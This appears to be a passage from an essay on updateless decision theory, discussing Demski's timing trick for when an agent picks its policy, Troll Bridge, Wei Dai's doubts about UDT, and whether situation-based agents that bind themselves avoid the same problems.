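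In another of Demski's examples, somebody builds an agent to plant flowers and switches it on only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it doesn't yet know that it exists when it picks its policy, planting is the better choice. But if its starting assumptions or first sensations already imply that it exists, it has no such reason to plant. Its choice therefore depends on whether its builder treated its existence as known from the start.

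Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone chooses the right moment for the agent to pick its policy, after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts that should not influence the policy. He gives no rule for finding that moment. Choosing earlier lets the agent pay Omega for easier digits, but also requires it to take stranger possibilities seriously. In a later comment, he says that an agent that ignores too much may let beings that don't exist control what it does, while one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate.

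In the same discussion, Richard Ngo asks whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to the most ignorant stage. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent can know exactly which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, which is too late, or has "lucked into the right prior without thinking".

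Even a well-chosen moment leaves some problems unsolved. Demski's agents occasionally pick a policy at random in order to learn. In a problem called Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses because of one of these random choices, a troll destroys the bridge and crossing is worth 0. According to Demski's proof sketch, which he hadn't checked in detail, the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing is always bad. Shortening the first stage only delays this, as long as the stage keeps growing.

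### Doubts from UDT's inventor and others

By 2023 Wei Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that its defenders might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. Besides logical uncertainty and selfish values, he lists a practical problem. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out which other agents will choose as it does. People can't do this, and he doesn't know how they should reason instead about the connection between their choices and those of others.

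Another item on Dai's list bears on the argument from wealth. Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents among them. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell who is who. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If 10% are CDT agents, the UDT agents do best by cooperating, which earns them 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents, who always defect, average 2.8, so the UDT agents end up poorer than the CDT agents even though they followed their best policy.

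Soto argues that updatelessness also won't reliably keep agents out of commitment races. Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning just means responding to new facts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees but says the difficulty lies in choosing those responses in advance. If the agent lets its later acts depend on what it learns, it can respond well to surprises, but others may be able to exploit it, as the ordinary driver exploited the open-minded woman. If it doesn't, it may follow a bad plan into a crash. Which choice is better depends on the prior, and two updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

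Yudkowsky gives a good answer to the charge that updateless agents must fear knowledge. But his answer leaves open which past self they should obey, and Soto's objection depends on that question. Two agents who have since learned all the same facts could still act on the different beliefs they held years ago.

### Whether the situation-based view escapes

A situation-based agent also starts from a prior and can fail to think of something important. But it always judges its options by its present beliefs, so it never has to decide which earlier standpoint to judge from. The man whom Omega asks about the toss in 1900 uses the last row of the table and keeps his $100. If the woman on the road thinks of reckless drivers in time, she can estimate how likely this driver is to swerve without working out what she should have believed before she set off.

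When such an agent has a chance to bind itself, it faces the same problem of timing as Demski's agent. Suppose it learns today that Omega will make her offer about the trillionth digit of pi tomorrow, and that she hasn't yet made her prediction. The agent would gain $4,950 on average by binding itself to pay. If it calculates the digit first and finds that it is odd, it will no longer want to bind itself. Omega can foresee this, so she won't give the agent the $10,000 if the digit is even. The agent therefore has to bind itself before doing the calculation. But if it binds itself too soon, it may miss something that a little more thought would have revealed, such as that Omega only picks digits she knows to be odd. Binding would then cost it $100 and gain it nothing.

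Dai makes a related point in the discussion of Soto's essay. A sophisticated chooser, who plans only what it will later be willing to do, never departs from its plans. But before learning how Omega's coin landed, it would, if it could, rewrite itself as an agent that pays. Dai describes this as a failure to endorse its own way of choosing. Situation-based theorists needn't regard that as a fault, but they need to say what the agent should turn itself into and how much it should think before doing so.

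An agent that binds itself has an advantage over an updateless agent because it uses the beliefs it has when it commits, which are its best so far, and can limit the commitment to a single offer. If it commits at the wrong time, it can still use everything it knows in its other choices. The mistake affects only that offer, whereas an updateless agent's choice of standpoint affects everything it does.

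The advantage shrinks as the commitment becomes more general. The general commitment discussed earlier is to act in every situation as it would have been good to have committed to act. Someone who makes it today still has to decide whether to judge what is "good" by today's beliefs or by those of some earlier time. If she uses today's beliefs and already knows how the coin landed in 1900, she has no reason to pay. If she uses earlier beliefs, she has to choose among the rows of the table, as an updateless agent does.
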